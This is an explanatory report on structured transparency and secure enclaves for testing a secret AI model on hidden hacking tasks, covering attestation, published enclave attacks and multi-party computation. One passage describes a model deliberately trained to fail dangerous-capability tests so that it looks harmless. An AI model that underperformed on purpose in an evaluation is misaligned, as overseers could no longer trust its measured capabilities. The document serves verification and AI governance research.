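# Structured transparency: answering specific questions about secret AI models

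## What structured transparency is

Structured transparency is a framework for letting an outsider learn the answer to an agreed question about secret information, and nothing else. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* as a general theory of how people share sensitive information. They worked at OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. By their definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. A standard example is an airport sniffer dog, which signals whether a suitcase holds explosives without revealing anything else about the contents to its handler.

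Now suppose a company or state, the owner, holds a secret AI model. An outsider, the verifier, wants a question about the model answered and must be able to trust the answer. The verifier has written 40 hacking tasks and keeps them secret too. In one task, the model might have to break into a mock web server by exploiting a flaw. Running a model on a set of tasks and scoring the results is called an evaluation. The two sides have agreed on an evaluation that gives a single yes or no answer to whether the model solves at least 20 of the 40 tasks. To run it, someone has to bring the model and the tasks together on one computer, but each side has good reason to keep its part on its own computers.

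The owner's secret is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) list what an owner is protecting: a massive capital investment, intellectual property, and capabilities that can be used for harm as well as good. If a model is good at hacking, its capabilities are probably the largest worry, because a verifier who received the weights to measure the danger would then have those capabilities too. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights just to hide test tasks from the owner.

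The verifier fears that the tasks will stop measuring the model's skill once the owner has seen them. They can get into the training data by accident, and the next version of the model then scores well on questions it has in effect already seen. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed that leaked test items inflate scores more in larger models. With hacking tasks, a score that is too low may be the more serious error. An owner who wants to look harmless could train the model to fail those 40 tasks while leaving its skill intact everywhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this kind of deliberate underperformance as a particular reason to hide test content from developers. The owner could also learn about unpublished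 software flaws by reading tasks that draw on them.

An ordinary remote connection protects only the model's owner. Most AI companies sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive replies. The weights never leave the company, but the company would receive the 40 tasks in plain text. The owner can sign a contract promising to keep no logs, but the verifier has to trust that promise, and even an honest owner can leak the tasks by mistake. The verifier also can't see which model produced the replies.

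### The four obstacles

The stand-off over the 40 tasks is an example of a general problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes four obstacles to a precise exchange of information between two parties.

The first problem is the copy problem, which is that anyone who shares information loses technical control of it, whatever the law says. OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* (2021) gives the example of a song file, which the first buyer can pass on to every other possible buyer. The entertainment industry responded with software that restricts what a customer's own computer will play. OpenMined is wary of that remedy because computers work by making copies, which only very invasive software can prevent, and because the freedom to copy also protects ordinary users. A verifier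 who received a file of model weights could likewise copy it and pass it on.

Bundling means that sharing one fact involves revealing others with it. A barman who checks a driver's licence only needs to know that the customer is old enough to drink, but he also sees a name, a home address and a date of birth. A card that said only "over 18" would convince nobody, because the photograph and other details tie the fact to the person at the bar. Similarly, the owner of the secret model could prove that it solved 23 tasks by handing over the full record of each attack, but those records would show how the model works. OpenMined adds that some bundles are artificial, such as when a website requires an email address to show an article because the site's operator wants the address. An owner who insists that no answer can be given without exposing everything may therefore be describing a technical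 limit or may simply prefer not to answer.

The edit problem is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell. Bluemke and colleagues describe a customer who receives a model that has passed an audit and wants to be sure that nobody has modified it since. In the hacking example, the owner could secretly run a weaker model on the 40 tasks.

A trusted third party, such as a laboratory, could receive both the weights and the tasks, run the test, and report a one-word result, but it would then know more than either side and need oversight itself. This is the recursive oversight problem. OpenMined gives the example of a student who works with medical records. To prevent misuse, the supervisor keeps the records on his or her own machine and observes everything the student does there. The supervisor can now misuse the records, so the university must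 watch the supervisor, and so on, with each new overseer also gaining access to the secret.

### The five components

The framework addresses these obstacles with five properties that a flow of information can have. Bluemke and colleagues introduce them with the analogy of a letter, where the text is the data and the journey through the post is the computation. The envelope, which keeps carriers from reading the letter, stands for input privacy. Leaving sensitive personal matters out of the text is output privacy. The signature is input verification, and a wax seal, which shows the recipient that nobody has tampered with the letter, is output verification. Flow governance is shipping the letter in a safe with a combination lock that only the addressee can open. The analogy makes the terms clear enough, but it fits the last two less well, because a letter only travels, while a test transforms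 its inputs.

**Input privacy** means that a computer can process information without showing it to those who run the computation or to the other party. The owner never sees the 40 tasks, the verifier never sees the weights, and whoever runs the machine sees neither. One way to achieve this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts its memory; another is cryptographic protocols. Input privacy protects the inputs and every intermediate step, but not the result. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency* (2021) gives the example of a postman who delivers a sealed letter to his own mother, who then reads it aloud to him. This doesn't violate input privacy, because he learned the contents only after he had delivered the letter.

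**Output privacy** means that the recipient of an answer cannot work back from it to the hidden inputs. Suppose the enclave keeps the weights secret but prints the commands that the model typed during all 40 attacks. The verifier would still learn the model's methods in detail, perhaps enough to train another model. A list of solved tasks would reveal less, a score out of 40 less still, and the agreed yes or no least of all. Privacy therefore depends on the choice of question as well as the choice of technology.

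A verifier who cannot look at the model cannot tell whether it is the right one. **Input verification** addresses this by proving that what went into a computation is what it was said to be. A basic tool is the hash, which OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* (2021) describes as a way of converting any digital file into one large number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. The owner could publish the hash of its weights in advance, and the test machine could recompute it before starting, so the verifier would know that the tested model is the one the owner had named. A hash cannot show whether that is the owner's best model. The owner also needs assurance, for instance that the 40 files really contain hacking tasks and not prompts designed to draw out the model's training data. More advanced techniques can prove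 a single attribute of a hidden input, so the barman could get cryptographic proof that a customer is over 18 without learning their date of birth.

**Output verification** is proof that the agreed computation ran correctly; here, that the machine ran all 40 tasks, scored each by the agreed rule, and compared the total with 20. Bluemke and colleagues recommend it where institutions compete, so that an evaluator can confirm that the owner did not alter the evaluation code. OpenMined uses the term more loosely, to cover any check that a hidden algorithm has the properties people want, such as fairness. Verification in the narrower sense does not show that the tasks were well chosen. If the verifier chose them badly, the test can run correctly and its result can still be a poor guide to what the model could do to a real network.

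The last guarantee is **flow governance**, the rules and mechanisms that determine who can approve, change or stop a flow of information. Without it, someone with the right password could alter the other four guarantees. OpenMined distinguishes control by one party, control by consensus, and control by a threshold, where an agreed share of the keyholders must consent. An owner with sole control of the test can halt a run that is going badly and blame a technical fault, while a verifier with sole control can replace the yes-or-no answer with the full record of the attacks. Consensus prevents both, but it gives each party a veto, which the owner can use to block every later question. A threshold, such as three keyholders out of five, removes the veto but leads to disputes over who appoints the five. Open University's *Structured Transparency*, a teaching page, describes a safe with one lock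 for each party, which suits two distrustful sides better than a safe that only the addressee can open.

The components match the obstacles fairly well. Input privacy addresses copying, because nobody can copy an input they never see. Output privacy addresses bundling by keeping surplus information out of the answer. Input verification detects edits. The problem of recursive oversight requires a combination of components. An auditor who can check that a test ran properly without seeing the data has little to misuse, and splitting control among several parties means that no single overseer holds the secret.

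Not every exchange needs all five components. According to the Open University page, output privacy is pointless when the same person supplies the input and receives the output, and parties who trust each other can often skip the proofs. An owner and a verifier who distrust each other need all five, but the components conflict, because verification has traditionally meant looking at the information, which the privacy components forbid. Modern cryptography and special hardware reduce this conflict but don't eliminate it, and adding verification may still reduce privacy somewhat, according to the same page.

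### Where the framework came from

Structured transparency has its philosophical roots in "contextual integrity", Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that people who care about privacy mainly want information to flow appropriately, rather than to be locked away, and that each social setting has its own norms for what is appropriate. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a doctor, but sending the same diagnosis to the patient's employer is a violation. The theory describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The hacking test roughly fits this scheme. The information concerns the owner's model, the owner sends it, the verifier receives it, its type is a single yes or no, and the terms might allow the verifier to brief its own government but forbid publication.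 Changing any one of these makes it a different flow, which the owner might well refuse.

Eric Drexler, a writer on future technologies, proposed the name, and Bluemke and colleagues thank him for it. The phrase was in print by 2019. Drexler's *Security without Dystopia* (2024) focuses more on surveillance and international security than on cryptography. It presents structured transparency as a set of controls that can be combined: a cap on the number of queries, filters on which queries the system accepts, time windows for access, and permissions that require several keys. Many of these controls are old. Census offices already restrict the types and numbers of queries that users may make, and Drexler counts Cold War inspection arrangements as examples too.

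*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* turned the idea into a framework in December 2020. The paper exists in two rather different versions. The original abstract names three fundamental problems (copying, bundling and recursive oversight) and uses open research, energy management and credit scoring as worked examples. In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues applied the framework to AI and listed editing as a fourth problem. They proposed using the five components for outside scrutiny of leading models, and for proving to users that the model serving them is the one an auditor approved. In the March 2024 revision of the original paper, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues treat copying as the root problem, which bundling, editing and "recursive enforcement" (the new name for recursive oversight) make worse.

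### How it differs from structured access

Structured access is a related idea with a confusingly similar name. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, uses the term for a way of releasing AI systems in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it through a controlled interface. An early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API to approved users, with limits on what they could do with it. Some controls restrict how people use the model, and others stop them from modifying or reproducing it to escape those restrictions. Shevlane writes that structured transparency governs what somebody knows about an AI system, while structured access goes further and governs what they can do with it.

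The distinction arises because a weights file is both a piece of information and a tool. Shevlane argues that disclosing some information and withholding the rest works well for plain facts, such as how many warheads a country has, but badly for know-how, because users either know too little to operate the technology at all or know enough to misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text, because its outputs were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could use the chatbot fully, and the rest could not use it at all. The question about the 40 tasks concerns a dangerous tool, but its answer is a plain fact, which the verifier can learn without being able to use the model for anything else. In its *Feedback on the draft Delegated Regulation on data access*, which comments on European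 rules for research into online platforms, OpenMined summarizes the general idea by saying that researchers "access answers instead of data".

Structured access can do part of the same job. Bluemke and colleagues argue that API access solves the copy and bundling problems for outside scrutiny, since evaluators can study a model's behaviour while the owner keeps the weights and can withdraw access. This does protect the owner's secret, but not the verifier's. Trask, Messing and colleagues object that an API exposes the test to the model's owner in plain text, and this objection seems decisive wherever the tasks have to stay hidden. The edit problem also remains, because API users have to trust that they are querying the model the owner says they are. An API may well be good enough for a university group that wants to measure bias with published questions, but not for running 40 secret hacking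 tasks on a model whose owner has a motive to cheat.

### What the framework cannot do

In 2020 the authors argued that the barriers to safe sharing were "less fundamental than they often appear". They are blunter about the limits of their idea in the revised abstract, where they write that the copy problem "is not solvable" and report progress only on the problems that amplify it. The tools work by avoiding copies, so if a rival has already stolen the weights, no enclave or protocol will make them secret again. The tools also cannot stop a verifier who learns that the model solved at least 20 tasks from telling an ally or a newspaper. The last part of the definition, about what people may do with what they learn, therefore depends on law, contract and self-interest once the answer leaves the machine. Drexler adds the practical burdens of complexity, reliability and trust in the system's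 design, and expects the challenges to increase with scale.

The framework also leaves the choice of purpose to whoever sets the rules. A company could satisfy all five components, analysing its users' behaviour under encryption without exposing any individual's data, and still use the findings to manipulate them. The Open University page therefore tells readers to ask whether an information flow is ethical, separately from how well the technology protects it. Likewise, a yes on the hacking test could support an agreement to restrain dangerous models or persuade the verifier's government to build a stronger one, with no change to the system that delivers the answer.

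## Secure enclaves and how far they can be trusted

The 40 tasks and the model weights have to be on the same computer, and somebody has to run that computer. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and messages in transit, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read its memory. A secure enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, prevents this by decrypting data only inside the chip. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) describes this as a separation of three roles: one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data.

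Enclaves are commercially available. Intel sells two kinds, SGX and the newer TDX, and AMD sells SEV-SNP. NVIDIA offers a similar feature, Confidential Computing, on its GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models. SGX originally protected a single program. An AI model needs the larger kind of enclave that TDX and SEV-SNP provide, which protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

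### How an enclave works

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues consider how a dishonest operator could read the customer's data, or run a different program and send back false results. An enclave has a defence against each, and both depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into every chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it never reveals, and a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key, so an outsider can tell a genuine chip from software that imitates one.

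To keep data private, the chip creates a new key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An operator who pulls out a memory module or a disk should find only encrypted data.

Encrypting the enclave's memory doesn't protect the tasks if the program inside sends them to the model's owner, so the verifier also has to know what that program is. While the machine starts up, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, first the firmware, then the core of the operating system, and so on up to the program that runs the test. The chip puts these hashes, called the enclave's measurements, into a report and signs it with its private key to produce the attestation.

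The report also contains a random number that the verifier has just sent and a public key that the enclave created at startup. Without the random number, the operator could replay an old report while running something else. The verifier encrypts the tasks with the public key, so in principle only the enclave described in the report can read them.

A measurement is a long number, so the verifier needs a way to connect it to software that a person can read. Reproducible builds provide the connection. The publisher releases the source code and a build process that gives a bit-for-bit identical file to everyone who follows it. The verifier can read the code, build it, hash the result and compare the hash with the attestation, or pay a trusted expert to do so. If the operator has substituted other software, one honest person can expose the fraud by rebuilding the released code and publishing the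 mismatch. Current practice falls somewhat short. In the 2026 trial on a Google DeepMind model, for example, outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds because the process takes private signing keys as inputs.

The owner and the verifier each check independently that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the random number is theirs, and that every measurement matches the software they expect. If any check fails, they send nothing. They also need to confirm that no one can access the software to change it after the check. An administrator who could still log in remotely could change the program once the chip had signed the report, so enclave software disables the keyboard, screen and remote login.

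Users cannot check the lowest layers this way, because Intel and AMD do not publish their processors' internal firmware code. Trask and colleagues accept this because users must already trust the same company's signature, and they point to two limits on the risk. The attestation report shows the firmware's version, so a verifier can refuse one with known flaws. All customers also get the same firmware, so an operator cannot prepare a special version for one victim.

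### One enclave for two distrustful parties

A cloud customer uses an enclave to protect data from the cloud company. The hacking test involves two customers who distrust each other as much as they distrust the operator. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, posed the standard version of this problem in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. With an enclave, one of them can start a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both millionaires check the attestation and then send their balances encrypted. Each learns who is richer and nothing else about the other's fortune.

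The test has the same structure, with weights and tasks in place of bank balances. But unlike the millionaires' program, the owner's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the verifier's scoring code may reveal the tasks. If either side hides its code, the other can't check whether that code leaks data. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts, provided the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list. These are elementary public operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none can send anything out of the enclave. The enclave checks this condition and attests to it, so the verifier knows that the owner's code can't send the tasks to the owner, even without knowing what the code does. This works only if the owner can build its software from public components.

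For the running example, the whole procedure would look like this:

1. The owner and the verifier agree on a program that gives the model each of the 40 tasks, scores the attempts, and prints "yes" if the model has solved at least 20.
2. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a toy model and a few harmless tasks, and develop against those.
3. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off, but it has no other special power.
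4. Each side sends a random number, receives an attestation, and compares the measurements with its own build.
5. The owner sends the encrypted weights and the verifier sends the encrypted tasks, along with any code of their own.
6. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave refuses to run until they have.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases one word to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

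The yes-or-no answer is itself a safeguard, because if the owner's hidden code were designed to leak a task through the result, it could output only "yes" or "no".

### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave on NVIDIA's H100 chip at less than 5%, citing NVIDIA's own engineers. Model size was the more serious limit until recently. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 chips. Enclaves can now span more than one GPU, although papers from 2025 often describe them as confined to one.

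NVIDIA first offered a mode that puts eight H100 or H200 chips in one protected virtual machine but leaves the links between them unencrypted to gain speed. The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption hardware for the links. NVIDIA states that its B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs, at up to 98% of normal speed when running a model, though that figure is a vendor's best case. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirms that their eight-GPU B200 systems work in this mode. Eight B200s hold well over 1,000 gigabytes, which is enough for the trillion-parameter model. Larger models could use the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that NVIDIA describes as the first trusted execution environment to span a whole rack, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform,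 confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Attestation is more complicated for such a rack because the verifier has to check dozens of processors and switches as one system.

### A working prototype

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a system of this kind for checking AI models against safety benchmarks, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). It also lets users confirm that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit, which the hacking test does not need but a regulator would want. After the audit, the enclave publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. When members of the public later use the model, another enclave checks that the weights it is running have the same hash, and signs each reply to confirm this.

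The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The researchers used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, and had to compress its weights to 4 bits each to fit it in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of a less compressed version of the model on an ordinary GPU. The enclave version scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 58.9% on the GPU, and did somewhat worse at summarizing text. The two versions produced toxic replies at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%. The enclave itself did not cause the losses, since the same compressed model scored about as well outside it. Schnabl and colleagues attribute most of the gap to compression and to a shorter limit on the text the model could take in. Such losses could still change the result of a test with a pass mark, because a model that solves 21 tasks at full precision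 might solve 19 when compressed.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on the GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of that difference comes from the lack of a GPU. An ordinary processor with the same number of cores and no enclave produced only 2.04 tokens per second, at $2.61 per 100,000. If each of the 40 hacking tasks took 100,000 tokens, the prototype would need 25 days and the GPU five and a half hours. The newer GPU enclaves remove most of this slowdown and expense, so *Attestable Audits* remains useful mainly for its design.

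### What happens when the operator cheats

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave does not make cheating impossible. They claim that the operator and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude, and that a user who thinks such collusion unlikely can be very confident in the result. Researchers have since shown that an operator with access to the hardware can seriously compromise an enclave's security alone.

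Researchers announced three attacks in the autumn of 2025. The first was Battering RAM, which KU Leuven researchers developed with colleagues at the University of Birmingham. WireTap followed from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports. Both worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In October the WireTap group extended its work to DDR5, the current type, as *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a fourth attack, which uses a cheaper and more compact device for DDR5 servers. All four attacks require someone to open the server and fit extra hardware.

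| Attack | Products affected | Cost of parts | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | under €50 | access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | under $1,000 | the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's attestation indirectly | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |
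| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | forged TDX attestations, and the readable memory of another customer's TDX enclave |

Losing an attestation key is worse than losing some data, because every other check relies on that key. An operator who has one can run an unprotected program and sign a report describing it as the agreed enclave. The random number would be fresh and all the measurements would match, so the verifier would send the 40 tasks to a machine where the operator could read them and return any answer. Chuang and colleagues did something close to this with NVIDIA's system. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and passed the checks while running AI software with no protection. They took a key from an Intel machine that had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status.

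Earlier work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000, so such attacks seemed limited to well-funded laboratories. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They trace the weakness to the makers' decision to use weaker encryption when they moved enclaves from personal computers to servers. This made it practical to raise the memory an enclave could protect from 512 megabytes to about a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't correct the weakness on existing processors with an update.

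The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Schneier disagrees, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The two positions are partly about different customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company mainly fears hackers and rogue administrators, and can leave physical security to that company. In the hacking test, the operator may be the opponent, so a product that assumes an honest operator gives little protection.

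An attestation does not normally show where a chip is. Since TEE.fail, some services that depend on enclaves have begun to check this, or to accept only specific chips they know are in secure buildings. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine without the user's knowledge. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The design in *Double Blind Evals* also ties the attestation to the connection, so its users would need to test it against the same attack.

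Some recent attacks need no physical access to the hardware. Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reported on in 2026, lets a malicious cloud host read and alter the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations, with a 100% success rate. In September, *Mior* (2026) achieved much the same through a related weakness. *SKYFALL* describes a third attack, in which highly privileged software recovers data from AMD's protected virtual machines. The makers cannot call these attacks out of scope, because they sell enclaves as protection against the host's own software. Firmware updates can often fix such flaws, but a verifier must know about a flaw to insist on the fix.

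Attestation also depends on cryptography. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, but they did not name the algorithms, so it is unknown whether attestation is affected.

### Evidence from services in daily use

Several companies now offer private inference, which means they run AI models inside enclaves so that customers can send prompts the companies can't read. The security record of private inference in late 2026 is useful evidence because these enclaves faced real attackers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviews several incidents that occurred during what Miller describes as a wave of AI-assisted exploits and research.

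One incident involved Phala, a company that offers only enclave-based services. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the attacker had also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave.

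Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's enclave. The company served its models with a popular open-source program and had never set a password on the program's administrative functions, which the attacker reached through a second bug. The attestation correctly showed that the enclave had loaded exactly the software NEAR had published, but that software was vulnerable.

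Publishing the code had not been enough to get the hole closed. The company teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR's software since July and noted the missing password in August, but did not find the two further steps that the attacker used. Miller also describes an encryption flaw in another service, Venice, that four volunteer reviews, including his own, had overlooked since March. He knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, from 2025, and of no rewards for reporting flaws in them.

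A one-off test is easier to defend than a public service. It can run a smaller program for a few days, with no connection to the internet, after experts from both sides have spent months reading the code. But the owner in this example may have an unusually good hacking model and could use it to search the shared software for flaws before the test. A verifier without a comparable model would be at a disadvantage in the review.

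### When the operator is a state

A cloud company that attacked its own enclaves would lose customers if anyone found out, and neither Intel nor AMD has an obvious reason to help it. A government that houses the machine has less to lose commercially, may have a strong interest in the secret, and has as much time alone with the hardware as it likes. De Meulemeester and colleagues needed one brief visit to the server, and they list compulsion by law enforcement among the ways an attacker could get access. According to KU Leuven's announcement, Battering RAM leaves no trace, and large-scale government surveillance is a possible route of attack. University teams produced these results with cheap parts, so intelligence agencies can very likely do more.

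A government that can give orders to the chip's maker may not need to open the machine. The verifier believes an attestation because the maker has certified the chip's public key. The government could order the maker to certify a key that the government had generated, and could then sign any attestation it wanted on any computer. It could also demand special firmware for one machine, so the argument that all customers get the same firmware is reassuring about a cloud company but not about such a government.

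Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. Suppose the United States owns the model, China is the verifier, and the test runs on American chips in an American data centre. China would have to trust that the US government had not tampered with the server or given any orders to the chipmakers, which are subject to US law. If China owned the model and the United States were the verifier, with the same chips in a Chinese data centre, the United States would have to trust China not to attack the hardware, and China would have to trust that the chips contained no hidden way to copy its model. Using Chinese chips would only reverse these suspicions.

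If the machine is in the owner's country, the verifier risks exposing its tasks and receiving a false answer. If it is in the verifier's country, the owner risks exposing the model's weights. The owner will therefore nearly always insist on keeping the machine in its own country, where the verifier has the least reason to believe the attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' enclaves, so that people can later choose which attestation to believe. Two rival states could use one American and one Chinese product. If the answers agreed, the result could be false only if both products had failed. But secrecy would be weaker, because the tasks and weights would have to enter both machines, and one broken machine could leak them. The approach makes more sense when the answer matters a great deal and the verifier could tolerate a leak of the tasks.

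Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider enclaves for this purpose, with the United States and China in mind. They expected basic versions to be available soon but doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against well-resourced states, and attacks published since then support that doubt. They also argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The main proposal for a stronger enclave combines inspection with technology.

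### Hardware that both sides inspect

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes a second layer of protection around the AI chip. Each chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small additional computer, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could read it, encrypt it, and sign statements about it. The processor's design would be public so that both states could study it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of all secrets inside, including the signing key. The detection system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set off the erasure remotely.

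The enclosure would counter the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 fairly directly, since all of them require access to components that it would cover. To address pressure on the manufacturer, the proposal would have all the parties monitor the supply chain for both the enclosures and the guarantee processors to their own satisfaction, instead of relying on one company's certificate.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes tamper-evident enclosures, which show afterwards that somebody has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which disable the chip when someone tampers with them. A third design derives the secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. One enclosure could cover a single chip, a rack or more. Makers of specialized cryptographic hardware have used such enclosures for decades,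 but seals have a mixed history. The same report notes that some from the Cold War were apparently breakable, and it suggests layering several kinds of protection.

Researchers disagree about how strong the enclosure has to be. The flexible-guarantee proposal aims for hardware that can resist a determined state. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers that standard too high and argues for tamper evidence, comparable to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Seals used in nuclear inspection don't have to keep anyone out, because a broken seal alerts inspectors in time for their governments to respond. Tamper evidence works well for ensuring that the answer is honest, since a verifier that finds a broken seal after the test can discard the result and ask what happened. But it protects secrets poorly, because a theft of the weights or the 40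 tasks would be discovered only after it had happened. A joint test therefore needs erasure as well as tamper evidence, at least for whichever secret the other side holds.

None of this hardware is ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that guarantee processors that measure a chip's computing work still needed research and had no working prototype, and that nobody had published an estimate of how much they would slow the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that engineers have not extensively tested existing tamper protection on high-performance AI chips. These chips give off far more heat than the hardware that protective enclosures usually hold, and intruders must not be able to get in through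 the paths that let the heat out.

Two governments that wanted to run the hacking test sooner could accept weaker guarantees and use existing technology. Most proposals for hardware guarantees are designed for large numbers of chips in regular use, but this test needs only one machine for a few days. Inspectors from both sides could choose a server at random from a larger stock, examine it, seal it, and watch it in person until the test was over. This would make it very difficult to attach a device to the memory unnoticed. The verifier could then accept attestations only from that server's chip, so keys stolen from other machines would be useless. These measures would not reveal a back door that the maker had built into the processor, because the inspectors can examine the circuit board but not the billions of transistors inside the chip.

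## Cryptographic methods that need no trusted chip

Inspectors can't rule out a back door inside a processor, so two rival states may prefer a method whose protection comes from mathematics. Each side then needs to trust only its own computers. Researchers have applied three such methods to language models. Secure multi-party computation splits every secret number between the parties. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a stated result is correct without revealing the data behind it.

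### Secure multi-party computation

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and multiplies them by billions of weights, so a method for multiplying and adding hidden numbers can do most of the model's arithmetic. In a small example, one weight in the owner's model is 17 and one number from the verifier's tasks is 5. The parties agree to calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

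The owner splits the weight 17 into two shares, 60 and 58, which sum to 118, or 17 modulo 101. It keeps the 60 and sends the 58 to the verifier. Because the owner chose the split at random, every weight from 0 to 100 is still equally possible to a verifier who sees only the 58.

Suppose first that the 5 is public. Each party multiplies its own share by 5. The owner gets 300, which is 98 modulo 101, and the verifier gets 290, which is 88. These add up to 186, which is 85 modulo 101, and 85 is 17 × 5. The parties exchange no messages until they combine their results. Adding hidden numbers is just as easy, since each party adds the shares it holds.

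In the real test the 5 is secret too, so the verifier splits it into, say, 70 and 36, and sends the 70 to the owner. The product (60 + 58) × (70 + 36) multiplies out into four parts. The owner can compute 60 × 70 and the verifier 58 × 36. The other two parts each multiply a share held by the owner by one held by the verifier, and sending those shares across would reveal the secrets.

The usual solution is to prepare random numbers in advance. The parties receive shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *c*, without learning the numbers themselves. Together they reveal only two differences: *d*, the weight minus *a*, and *e*, the task number minus *b*. These show nothing about the secrets, because the random numbers act as masks that the parties use once. The product is then

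weight × task number = *c* + *d·b* + *e·a* + *d·e*

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. With *a* = 30 and *b* = 40, for example, *c* is 89, *d* is 88 and *e* is 66, all modulo 101. The four terms come to 89, 86, 61 and 51, which sum to 287, or 85 again.

Multiplying two hidden numbers therefore takes an exchange of messages and a fresh set of random numbers. One exchange can cover a whole table of weights. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) explains that most of the overhead comes from the steps between multiplications, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities. Each of these steps needs several rounds of messages, although they are a small part of the computation when a model runs normally.

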